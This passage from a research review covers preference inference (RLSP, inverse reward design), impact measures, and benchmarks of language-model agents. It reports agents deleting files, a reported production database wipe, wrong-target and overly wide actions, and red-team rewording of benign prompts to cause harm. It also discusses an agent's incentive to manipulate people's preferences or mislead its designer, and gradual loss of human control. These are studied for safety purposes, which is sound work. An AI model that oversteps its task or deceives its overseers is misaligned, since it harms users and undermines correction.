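Shah points out that RLSP could infer that people want more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, since they have been adding it for a long time. They have added it mostly as a side effect of heating, transport and industry, and an algorithm that treats the state of the world as the result of people's choices can mistake side effects for goals. The right features and dynamics would help, since an algorithm that modelled engines could attribute the gas to a wish to travel. But if every possible past in which people travelled also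 produced the gas, the evidence couldn't show whether they liked the gas, disliked it a little or didn't care.

IRD doesn't need people to have shaped the world. If all of Alice's training environments contain the same amount of oxygen, the reward weight on oxygen stays uncertain, as the weight on lava did. A worst-case planner would then avoid changing the air, provided that one of its features measures oxygen and that it uses normal air as its reference point. RLSP's single estimate of that weight would stay at zero, so it would not protect the air.

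### Several people, and people who change

RLSP models past behavior as that of one person with one fixed reward. Suppose Alice likes a room at 18 degrees and Bob likes it at 24, so they agree to set the thermostat to 21. An algorithm that assumes a single occupant will infer a preference for 21 degrees, which neither of them has. A robot that relied on this inference would keep the room at 21 even when Alice was home alone.

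The state of a home mostly reflects the wishes of whoever was able to change it. The colour of the walls in a rented flat may show what the landlord likes and nothing about the tenant. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning in general doesn't specify whose reward an agent should learn, or how to combine different people's values. The same question arises for IRD if a team writes the proxy. Having several people can also make the inference easier. One proposal is to separate their different tasks from the frame conditions they share, but that works only for shared preferences.

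People's preferences also change. Suppose Alice bought an exercise bike two years ago, used it for a month and has walked around it ever since. With a two-year horizon, RLSP infers one reward to explain both the purchase and the bike's continued presence, so it will probably conclude that she wants a bike. (In the moving boxes example, her plan was unfinished but her preferences hadn't changed.) Under IRD, a proxy similarly reflects only what the designer wanted when she wrote it.

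An agent might also change those preferences itself. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. They show that an agent can have a reason to do this even if it thinks the new preferences are very unlikely to be genuine. Suppose helping Alice without manipulating her gives a reward of 10. The agent could instead manipulate her into pursuing something very easy to achieve. It thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that this would count as what she really wants, which would give a reward of 500, and otherwise the reward would be 8. The expected reward from manipulating her is 12.9, so an agent that maximises expected reward would do it.

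The agent can't have influenced evidence from before it arrived, such as a proxy that Alice wrote in advance or the state of her home when the agent first sees it. This advantage disappears if the agent keeps learning from a home it has helped arrange.

### How much a slightly wrong model costs

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. This depends on the kind of error, according to recent theoretical work.

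Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider an observer who watches somebody still learning what to do. They first assume only that the learner's average loss, compared with the best behaviour, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find out which action is best by copying what she did last. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much better that action is than the alternatives. A robot might learn from Alice that it should go around the vase, but not whether saving an hour would be worth breaking it.

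If she keeps making Boltzmann-rational mistakes as her estimates of the rewards improve, the observer can learn more, because how often she makes each mistake depends on how much reward she thinks it loses her. If β is 1 and she eventually takes the detour 88 per cent of the time, she must value it about 2 units more than the shortcut. This stronger conclusion depends entirely on the assumption that her mistakes are Boltzmann-rational.

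Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study errors in the model's parameters. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 (the rewards rank all plans identically) to 1 (they rank them in opposite order). They prove that if the agent is even slightly wrong about the dynamics or about how much the person discounts the future, the standard models can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is about the distance between most pairs of rewards.

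The reason is that some large changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour under the assumed parameters. Suppose the robot assumes that each step Alice has to wait multiplies a reward's value to her by 0.9, but the correct figure is 0.91. Now suppose a change to her reward adds 900 points to one step of a route and subtracts 1,000 from the next. At 0.9, the change is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the robot can't tell from her behaviour whether her reward includes it. At 0.91, it is worth 900 − 0.91 × 1,000 = −10, which could make her choose a different route. Scaling up both numbers increases this difference without limit.

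Their example for dynamics uses a slippery floor. To put numbers on it, suppose that when Alice steps right, she is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. Here are two possible rewards, with the signs reversed for moves to the left.

| | Straight right | Either diagonal to the right | Average on the slippery floor | On a firm floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
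| Second reward | −3 | 3 | 1 | −3 |

Alice heads right under both rewards. If the robot thinks the floor is firm, it infers that she likes moving straight right, although she dislikes it under the second reward.

A wrong value of β does much less harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) found that it is one of the departures from the standard models that an inference can tolerate. If the robot knows a person's behaviour completely, misjudging β only multiplies her inferred reward by a constant, which doesn't change how it ranks plans. But the constant can still matter for RLSP, which adds the inferred reward to a specified one. If the inferred weights are all twice as large as they should be, the robot may stop doing its task.

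These results concern the worst case, and people are unlikely to have rewards like the ones in the examples. Skalse and Abate suggest that an agent might avoid some of these problems by considering only a restricted set of rewards, if the set includes the true reward. A short list of features is one such restriction. It may protect IRD and RLSP from some errors in the dynamics, but it also increases the chance that no candidate reward fits, as with the yellow target.

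Hong and colleagues are more hopeful. They too construct a bad case, in which a person differs from the agent's model by as little as one likes but the inferred reward is badly wrong. To do so, they have to place her biases at exactly the actions that the agent happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under two further conditions they prove that

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·D

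Here θ* denotes the true parameters of the reward, θ̃ the inferred ones, and D the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions. Halving D therefore halves the limit on the squared error. The limit requires that enough behaviour could identify the reward uniquely, and that a smoothness condition of strength c holds. Roughly, the smoothness condition means that if somebody prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never causes her to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many natural biases satisfy it, but they also give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

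They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, so an agent that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where they were trying to land. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the researchers made the agent's model of the players more realistic, and they found no sign that a small error in the model caused a large one in the reward.

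This is encouraging, but the agent had to infer only one number, the position of the pad. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring success by how close the inferred numbers are to the true ones. A slight liking for broken vases and a slight dislike of them are numerically close, but they rank a broken vase and an intact one in opposite order.

Neither analysis covers an agent that sees a single state but not the behaviour that led to it. Shah expected RLSP to be more fragile than inference from long recordings of what people do, because slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the available actions could lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

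## The dispute over impact measures that ignore human values

An agent can misjudge people's preferences in many ways, so some researchers are looking for a value-agnostic impact measure, a safeguard that an agent can compute without knowing what people want. Relative reachability comes close because it considers only which states an agent can still reach, and attainable utility preservation comes close when its auxiliary goals are random. Critics doubt that such a measure can be useful.

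### Insurance against learning the wrong values

In 2018 Alexander Turner, who led the work on attainable utility preservation, listed the properties he wanted in an impact measure, including that it should work with any goal and in any environment. It should penalize a plan that would do great damage if somebody switched the agent off halfway through. It should also be value-agnostic. Turner reasoned that people need an impact measure mainly in case they fail to give an AI system the right values, and a measure that relies on those same values will probably fail too.

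Suppose value learning goes badly wrong in one system out of ten, and an impact penalty also fails in one out of ten. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail in one system out of a hundred. But if the penalty's definition of harm comes from the learned values, both could fail in the same one out of ten, and the penalty would then add no protection.

Turner's other reason was that a measure which reliably distinguished good changes from bad ones would already solve the larger problem. An agent could maximise the good changes without needing a separate penalty.

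A commenter on one of his earlier proposals for protecting vases similarly argued against impact measures in general, saying that an AI system that knew people's values well enough to cause only good side effects wouldn't need a penalty for side effects. Turner agreed, but replied that designers may not know whether a system has the right values, so they may want off-switches and impact measures for extra safety.

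This is a good reason to want an independent safeguard, but it doesn't show that one exists. Even a correct penalty can fail if the reward is wrong. In a 2019 discussion, a commenter called Vaniver pointed out that an agent will accept the penalty if its reward for the result is far too high. For example, a penalty of 100 points won't stop an agent that expects 1,000 points for a harmful plan. Attainable utility preservation partly avoids this by assuming rewards between 0 and 1.

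The safeguard may not have to be completely independent. Using a slightly wrong reward only to calculate a penalty might do little harm, even if maximising that reward could be catastrophic. Turner agreed with a commenter who suggested this. His experiments give it some support, since his agents tended to remain able to pursue the correct reward even when it wasn't among their auxiliary goals.

### Which changes to count

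Vaniver was replying to Turner, who had asked other researchers for their best reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures. Daniel Filan answered that turning on any computer that does important work changes the world enormously at the level of particles. Its heat moves air molecules, which alters later weather. People who wait for its results do things at different times, meet different people and have different children.

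Filan therefore thought that a workable measure would need a description of the world very close to the one people use to judge outcomes. Learning this description might take as much human input as learning people's values. In that case, designers could use value learning instead of the measure. He called this an impression rather than a belief.

Victoria Krakovna, who had developed relative reachability, had similar concerns. A robot that can't detect air molecules can't take their positions into account, but it might also miss a poisonous gas. She thought irrelevant details would be hard to filter out automatically, and that a measure might not be able to be both useful and truly value-agnostic. Unpredictable effects were another concern. People don't usually hold someone responsible for the distant consequences of taking a different route to work. But if a penalty ignored such effects,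 an agent that could predict them might cause them on purpose.

Turner's answer was to measure what an agent can do instead of how the world has changed. He compared two actions. One rotates a distant shell of the universe that nobody can ever reach, and the other ruins the Earth except for what the person judging the actions needs to survive. Relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum penalty, because it cuts off every state that would otherwise have been reachable. A measure based on abilities gives ruining the Earth the larger penalty, since nobody could have used the distant shell.

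This example shows that a measure can ignore some irrelevant changes without any information about human values. It doesn't fully answer Krakovna, who expected most randomly chosen goals to be about things like the positions of air molecules. Turner asked about using just one auxiliary goal, remaining switched on, and Krakovna agreed that her objection didn't apply to it. However, a penalty based on that goal would mainly discourage the agent from making itself harder to switch off, and would give it little reason to go around a vase.

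*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water in its way. To take the fastest route, the robot has to kick the bucket into the pool. It makes the same physical change whatever water the bucket holds, but the change is not always as easy to reverse. If the bucket holds ordinary water, the robot can refill it afterwards. If somebody has carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring it takes a lot of work. If the water is from a dead husband's last bath, the robot can never restore it.

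Turner replied that his agent would walk around the bucket, with no real risk. But Armstrong argued that nearly every action does irreversible harm according to some possible goal, so an agent that avoided all such actions would do nothing. The robot has to be able to kick the bucket when nobody cares about the water and kicking it is worthwhile.

Michael Cohen pointed out in the same discussion that a value-agnostic measure could distinguish some of these cases. Most goals that involve the industrial water depend on its salts, not its exact molecules. Spilling it therefore sets those goals back by roughly the effort needed to make more, and the penalty can reflect that effort. This works for the industrial water but not for the bathwater, which a robot could easily replace with an identical mixture that would be worthless to the widow.

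The bucket example shows that a measure without information about preferences will get some ordinary cases wrong, but not that it would miss a catastrophe. Turner agreed with Krakovna that such a measure can't account for whether the water is precious. He said their deeper disagreement was about what an impact measure is for. He mainly wanted to stop an agent from taking power away from people, so that they could still get the agent to do what they wanted.

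### Preventing catastrophe and being useful

Rohin Shah, who led the work on RLSP, separated these aims into three requirements. An impact measure should prevent catastrophes, still let the AI system do what people want, and be value-agnostic in its design. He thought all three would be very hard to achieve together. Turner later stopped endorsing his own longer list and said Shah's three requirements were about right.

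Shah worried that no weight on the penalty would satisfy the first two requirements. For example, two plans might each earn an agent 100 points, but the useful plan might have a measured impact of 50 and the catastrophic one an impact of only 30.

| Weight on the penalty (λ) | Useful plan | Catastrophic plan |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | worthwhile | worthwhile |
| Between 2 and 3.3 | not worthwhile | worthwhile |
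| Above 3.3 | not worthwhile | not worthwhile |

The penalty allows the catastrophe if its weight is low, blocks useful work if its weight is high, and does both if its weight is intermediate. This problem would not arise if every catastrophe had a higher measured impact than every useful plan.

Turner thought this might be true, and said he had yet to see a terrible scenario with a low objective impact. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that the default danger was more gradual. Increasingly powerful AI systems could make the world change faster until people could no longer understand or direct it. The terrible outcomes wouldn't necessarily involve more impact than the intended ones. Turner answered that limiting each system's impact could at least slow this process down. Christiano's scenario shows that stopping one agent from suddenly seizing power may not be enough,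 though it doesn't show that an impact measure would fail to stop such an agent.

Shah also argued that usefulness had to be an explicit requirement. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point, and a penalty subtracts 2 points whenever it acts. It will always do nothing, which earns 0. Shah thought this penalty satisfied nearly everything on Turner's original list, even though the agent would be useless.

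Shah gave another example of why values might matter. If people had cared enormously about being better than machines at board games, then AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, would have been a catastrophe. A measure with no knowledge of values couldn't tell that people don't care that much. Turner replied that people can switch a Go program off, so losing to it doesn't stop them from pursuing their goals. Shah accepted that the example was extreme, but pointed out that people can also replace a broken vase. Turner said his penalty for breaking a replaceable vase would be small, but large enough to make an agent go around the vase if it didn't need to break it.

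Wei Dai raised a more serious exception. People might want an AI system never to cause extreme suffering, even if it left all their future options intact. Turner expected his method to discourage this because people would probably respond by switching the agent off, but that assumes they would find out. Preserving people's options protects them from losing control of the future, but it isn't a complete definition of avoiding harm.

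RLSP isn't value-agnostic, but this lets it encourage changes that people want, such as putting the last battery in the toy train. Shah said it wasn't designed to prevent catastrophes either. He didn't imagine it as "a drop-in replacement for impact measures", and he warned against using the inferred preferences as a complete goal for an AI system. It was meant to prevent some bad outcomes and learn more about people's preferences without requiring more work from them. The gridworld comparisons between RLSP and the penalties therefore test ordinary good behaviour, not which method would better restrain a powerful agent with the wrong goal.

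### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) tried to define side effects without listing what people value. They reasoned that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. If a robot breaks a vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. Their agent therefore gets extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. Each task is to reach a particular state of the world, and the simplest version treats all states as equally likely goals.

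This reward alone can make the agent interfere with other people. In the sushi restaurant, for example, the agent has a reason to take the dish before the customer eats it, because every task that requires the dish then remains possible. Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive, which is a reason to depart from a default course of action even when the agent has no task of its own.

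They analyse the incentive in a world with two states and a discount factor γ. By default, the world moves permanently from the first state to the second, but the agent can prevent this. For example, the first state might be "dish on the belt" and the second "dish eaten". If γ is 0.99, the agent has a reason to interfere unless future tasks that need the dish gone are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need it there.

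To remove the incentive, they compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that followed the default course, such as doing nothing, during the current task. Both agents then head for the same future goal, and the reward depends on whichever takes longer:

γ^max(n, n′)

Here n is the number of steps the real agent needs and n′ is the number the reference agent needs. If γ is 0.9 and the reference agent needs three steps, the real agent gets 0.73 if it needs three steps and 0.59 if it needs five. It still gets only 0.73 if it needs two, so it gains nothing by improving on the default. If the customer has eaten the dish in the reference world, the reference agent can never reach a goal that requires the dish, so the real agent gets nothing for that goal, even if it takes the dish.

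Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the interference incentive when actions have predictable results. In that case, the reward also produces the same incentives as relative reachability. They tested it in gridworlds, including two in which the agent had to collect coins and could permanently trap boxes along the way. The table gives the average number of times per run that the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect.

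| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Neural-network approximation with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

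A reward for being able to return to the start fails in the coin worlds because collecting a coin is irreversible. The agent then loses this reward whatever it does with the boxes, so it has no reason to be careful with them. The future-task reward still gives it a reason to keep each box movable. The exact calculation ran out of memory in the world with three coins, and the approximation was less reliable.

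The experiments support the idea that preserving options prevents common side effects in small worlds. They don't show that treating all goals as equally likely would work in a real house, where most possible states differ only in details that nobody cares about. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn from human feedback which future tasks are likely, which would make the measure depend partly on people's preferences. The later review *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* says a weakness of the future-task method is that it doesn't distinguish good high-impact outcomes from bad ones. It also notes that the method requires the agent to observe the complete state of the environment.

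### Where preferences enter a penalty

Lindner and colleagues found the same problem in 2021 by examining the three choices involved in designing an impact penalty: the baseline, the distance measure and the weight.

The baseline has to allow an agent to undo some of its effects but not others. In the earlier examples, the robot should close the front door behind it but shouldn't put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues explain that opening the door is only a means to the robot's task, whereas the intact vase is a consequence of the task and probably the reason somebody assigned it. They suggest using a causal model so that the agent doesn't undo the effects of reaching its goal. This might work without a full account of human values, but it requires a clear goal, which many tasks lack.

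The distance measure has to account for the chaos that worried Filan. If every movement alters the weather, a strong penalty stops the agent from moving, while a weak one may fail to prevent a hurricane. Lindner and colleagues argue that describing the world in less detail isn't enough, because the weather is a large-scale feature. A more promising idea, which they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities instead of two exact futures. A robot crossing a room would hardly change the probability of a hurricane, whereas deliberately causing one would change it a great deal. Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that implemented this idea.

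Even this wouldn't let an agent distinguish good changes from bad ones. The distance measure also needs some information about value, as the example of a chemical plant releasing harmless or toxic waste shows. Designers can provide it through the auxiliary goals of attainable utility preservation, but Lindner and colleagues warn that designers could make mistakes in those goals too. This would bring back the original problem, although a mistake in a penalty may do less damage than one in the main reward.

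The weight on the penalty has to reflect how important the task is compared with its side effects. Krakovna suggested that a robot on its way to put out a fire should have a low weight, so that it can knock over the bucket of water, but someone still has to judge that putting out the fire matters more than keeping the water in the bucket.

### Using only some information about preferences

Krakovna took a middle position in her comments on Armstrong's article. She thought an impact measure could use information about people's preferences as long as it needed less than value learning in general. Armstrong agreed. The bucket example shows that a measure needs some of this information, but it doesn't need all of it, because people with very different values can often agree that an action has little impact.

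Krakovna regarded RLSP as an example, because it effectively learns an impact measure from the state of the world without asking anyone. Suppose a robot finds the bucket sealed in the middle of a busy hallway, where people must have stepped around it for months. The robot can infer that somebody probably wants to keep the water, even though it doesn't know about the husband.

Cohen suggested using such evidence in a more limited way. An agent could infer which features of the world people seem to care about, without learning which changes they like, and penalize irreversible changes to those features. This could preserve some of the insurance that Turner wanted. If a robot wrongly inferred that Alice likes broken vases, RLSP would give it a reason to break them. A penalty on any irreversible change to a vase would still discourage breaking them, but it would also discourage irreversible changes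 that Alice wanted.

Another approach is for an agent to consider how its actions will affect the future well-being and agency of others. The talk *Epistemic Side Effects* extends earlier work on this approach to cover false beliefs that an action may cause. For example, if a passenger tells a driver to turn right, the driver may wrongly assume that the passenger has checked for cyclists. A penalty that tracked only physical objects might not apply to the instruction itself, even though following it could kill a cyclist.

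An agent could also ask about a particular action instead of learning a general rule. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high impact score as a signal to ask the designer for feedback. The robot could then ask whether it may kick the bucket, which it can't determine from its sensors. This would help with ordinary side effects as long as the questions were infrequent and the designer knew the answers. It would protect less well against a capable agent with the wrong goal, which might have a reason to mislead the designer about its plan.

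## Language models as a source of unstated preferences

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, much of which bears on what people want left alone. The models can therefore answer questions about vases and lava without anyone writing a feature for either. By contrast, Shah and colleagues had to give their robot a feature for broken vases before it could infer how much they mattered, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to supply a prior over what Alice might want.

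Suppose Alice's robot uses inverse reward design (IRD) with a prior taken from a language model. The robot learns nothing about lava from her proxy reward, so its behaviour there depends on the prior. When lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 were equally likely, the shortcut across the lava had an average score of −1 and beat the detour's −6. If the language model's prior instead gives −10 a 95 per cent probability and 0 a 5 per cent probability, the shortcut averages −10.5, and the robot takes the detour without any worst-case planning. A language model's prior would also send the robot towards a pot of gold, which a worst-case planner avoids. Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) can't infer that people want oxygen, because nobody arranged for it to be there, but human writing covers such things too.

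But this knowledge is about people in general, so it doesn't reveal which of two identical vases belonged to Alice's grandmother, or which of three versions of a program she no longer needs.

### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

A language-model agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands. Such an agent can describe a risk correctly and then take it anyway. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, measured the difference in an environment where a second language model imitates the tools, so that nothing real gets damaged. They collected 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky, and built three tests from each one:

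1. The model reads a general description and judges whether the action is risky. In one case, a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.
2. The model reads the full record of the run and makes the same judgement.
3. The model takes over just before the risky step and decides what to do.

Every model passed more than 98 per cent of the first tests. Pass rates ranged from 60 to 88 per cent on the second tests and from 5 to 26 per cent on the third. Models with better general scores did not show a smaller gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it.

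All the cases were risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got full marks on the first two tests. The low scores on the third test don't show how often agents cause harm in general, because the researchers chose situations in which some agent had already gone wrong. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

It was easy to get the models to use much of the knowledge they had left unused. Averaged over eight models, the pass rate on the third test was 14 per cent with an ordinary prompt and 45 per cent with a prompt that included safety guidelines. It reached 69 per cent when a separate step restated the situation in general terms and a second copy of the model then criticised each proposed action.

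Tang and colleagues don't compare their results with IRD or RLSP, but neither method has this gap. In both, the inferred weights go into the reward that the planner maximises. A robot that infers that Alice doesn't want the vase broken will go around it unless the reward for its task outweighs the penalty for breaking it. A language model has no such mechanism linking its answers to its commands, so developers have to create the link by training. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers may have done most of this training on conversations rather than on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

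How often agents cause harm depends heavily on how researchers choose the tasks. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reworded harmless instructions, keeping them to what a user might plausibly write, to find versions that led an agent to do damage. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, they succeeded for up to 72.5 per cent of their starting instructions on operating-system tasks and 60.8 per cent on tasks across several applications. Because they were searching for wordings that caused harm, the rate for ordinary requests is presumably much lower. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) cite ClawsBench, a test in which agents working with mock mail, calendars and documents took unsafe actions in 7 to 33 per cent of runs.

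### Instructions that leave something out

In 2026 a coding agent reportedly deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on it. The agent had a task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, but its instructions did not confine it to that copy. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this case as an example of an underspecified instruction and presents a benchmark built to find out which omissions do the most harm.

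The benchmark has 69 routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old branches (parallel versions of a program) or undoing a release. The researchers based each job on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. They then wrote 32 versions of the instruction for every job, 2,208 in all, by varying three things:

- how clearly the instruction states what to do, at four levels
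- how precisely it identifies the object, at four levels, from a full name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates
- whether a mistake would stay within a small system or spread through a shared one that other people use

The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same in all 32 versions, so any difference in behaviour comes from the wording. After each run, a program compares the system with its state before the run. It records a wrong target if the agent changed something other than the intended object, and an overly wide action if the agent did something broader or more destructive than the job required. A run can include both mistakes.

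Ji and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. They turned off all permission requests. The table gives percentages of all runs.

| Harness and model | Intended change only | Wrong target | Too wide | Either mistake | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
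| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

In many runs the agent changed nothing. When it acted, it made at least one of the two mistakes between 55.8 and 67.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-v4 did the job correctly most often but also made the most mistakes, because it acted in 83 per cent of runs and rarely asked.

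Leaving out the object mattered most. The next table covers only the runs in which an agent acted, and again gives percentages.

| Instruction | Intended change only | Wrong target | Too wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object fully named | 67.9 | 9.6 | 31.4 |
| Object described most vaguely | 8.6 | 75.1 | 87.0 |
| Action fully stated | 50.9 | 31.9 | 47.3 |
| Action described most vaguely | 29.4 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
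| Small system | 42.4 | 37.3 | 54.9 |
| Shared system | 43.0 | 37.6 | 54.3 |

We would expect roughly this if a language model's knowledge is about people in general. An agent can often interpret a vague request when it could apply to only one object, but it can't work out from general knowledge which of several old branches this user means. Ji and colleagues report that the agents picked a plausible candidate from the surrounding files and went ahead.

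The last two rows are more worrying, because the agents were almost as willing to act when a mistake would affect other people (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would not (65.5 per cent). An agent that planned with an explicit reward would behave differently. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure of the target, the right deletion earns 1 point and asking a question loses half a point. If a wrong deletion loses 2 points, the expected score is 0.7 for acting and 0.5 for asking, so the agent acts. If a wrong deletion loses 50 points, the expected score for acting falls to −4.1, so it asks. Ji and colleagues do not compare the agents with a reward-maximising planner, but they do recommend training models to be more cautious when an action is irreversible or far-reaching.

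The agents asked more often as the object became vaguer. Ji and colleagues explain that when the object is missing, the agent has a question that somebody can answer, whereas a larger potential for damage doesn't point to any particular missing fact. Claude Haiku in Claude Code asked in 42.0 per cent of runs on small systems and only 47.1 per cent on shared ones.

The harness also affected how often an agent asked the user a question. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs in Codex, its own developer's harness, and in 10.5 per cent in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking questions. They recommend harnesses that have one, but in this case the share of runs with a mistake was about the same in both harnesses. The share with only the intended change was lower in Codex, at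 15.5 per cent compared with 25.3 per cent in OpenCode. The model seems to have asked in many cases that it would otherwise have got right. A question helps only if the agent can tell where it needs one, and with active queries to a designer, the agent could fail to ask where it needed to.

How often agents acted too widely also depended on the kind of job. They did so in 14 to 38 per cent of runs when the job concerned a single object, such as a branch or a stored file, but in 59.8 per cent of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2 per cent on infrastructure and monitoring. In the last two kinds of job, even a change meant for one service goes through settings that many services share.

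Real companies usually require someone to approve such changes, and an experienced operator would know things about the organisation that the test containers left out. None of the three models was a frontier model by the end of 2026. The figures are therefore better evidence of which omissions lead to problems than of how often current agents cause them.

### Telling agents what their tools do

One response is to label the tools. Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office, EffectWorld, in which each tool has one of four labels. A "pure" tool only computes something, a "read" tool retrieves data, a "write" tool makes a reversible change, and a "destructive" tool makes an irreversible one. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. The agent must propose any destructive action and wait for the user to confirm it. Because the labels are explicit, a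 program can check whether the agent followed this rule, so no human or second model has to judge the result.

The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, these rules in words, but in one set of tests it still deleted or sent things without confirmation 94 times. They then trained it on examples of correct behaviour, which raised the share of tasks it completed from 53 to 99 per cent on familiar kinds of task, from 52 to 81 per cent on unfamiliar ones, and from 74 to 83 per cent in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Training it against examples of mistakes brought no further improvement.

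Asking for confirmation carried over less well. A model trained without the labels learned to associate confirmation with particular tool names, and asked for it much less often when the tools were new. Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions helped only a little. In tasks where the user named a contact who could be any of several people, none of the trained versions learned to ask which one.

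Kovalenko and Redchych connect their work to side-effect penalties in reinforcement learning, including relative reachability. Their method shares a weakness with those penalties. Deleting a junk message and deleting the only copy of a wedding photograph are both destructive, so the agent asks about both. Somebody also has to write the labels, much as somebody had to write the features for IRD and RLSP. Tool developers already publish similar labels through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, but Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools that found these labels too coarse to describe what a call does.

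### A user's existing work as evidence

To score agents, Ji and colleagues listed everything in each test system that had to stay untouched. AppWorld, another benchmark that Kovalenko and Redchych describe, runs agents in nine simulated applications and checks the final database for unwanted changes. The protected items in both benchmarks serve as frame conditions. Neither benchmark was designed with RLSP in mind, but one can ask how well RLSP's reasoning would identify these items from the state of a computer.

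Inferring preferences from the state of the world would often work poorly for files, because files stay where they are without any effort. An old file on a large disk survives whether or not anybody wants it, so its survival is as uninformative as the far-away vase's.

A file's survival is much stronger evidence that people want it if they regularly delete unwanted files. Suppose a team tidies a folder once a month, deleting each unwanted file with probability 0.8 and accidentally deleting each wanted file with probability 0.02. A wanted file survives three clear-outs with probability 0.94 and an unwanted one with probability 0.008, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 118. A language-model agent might recognise the clear-outs from the folder's history, whereas the designer of an RLSP agent would have to model them in advance.

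Half-finished edits in a program raise the same difficulty as Alice's packed boxes. Somebody put effort into the edits, so an agent that finds them shouldn't discard them to make its own task easier. But if the agent assumed that the current state was the finished result of the user's efforts, it would conclude that she wanted the program half-finished. A language model could recognise the program as a step in a longer plan, because its training data includes many unfinished programs.

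### Instructions as evidence in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but it also counts other evidence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people prefer.

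*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which OpenAI rejects two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", and one that privately decides what somebody "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to information she lacks or consequences she has overlooked, and to raise these with her where appropriate. It should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

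OpenAI's approach and IRD both start from the idea that people write instructions with certain situations in mind, and that the instructions are less reliable elsewhere, though OpenAI does not make the comparison itself. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) come close to making it in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. They treat a user's prompt as a proxy reward and her intention as the true reward, and ask what she must have left unspecified for an unwanted shortcut to look like the best plan. They propose using the answers to catalogue faulty task descriptions, whereas an IRD agent would use them to decide what to do.

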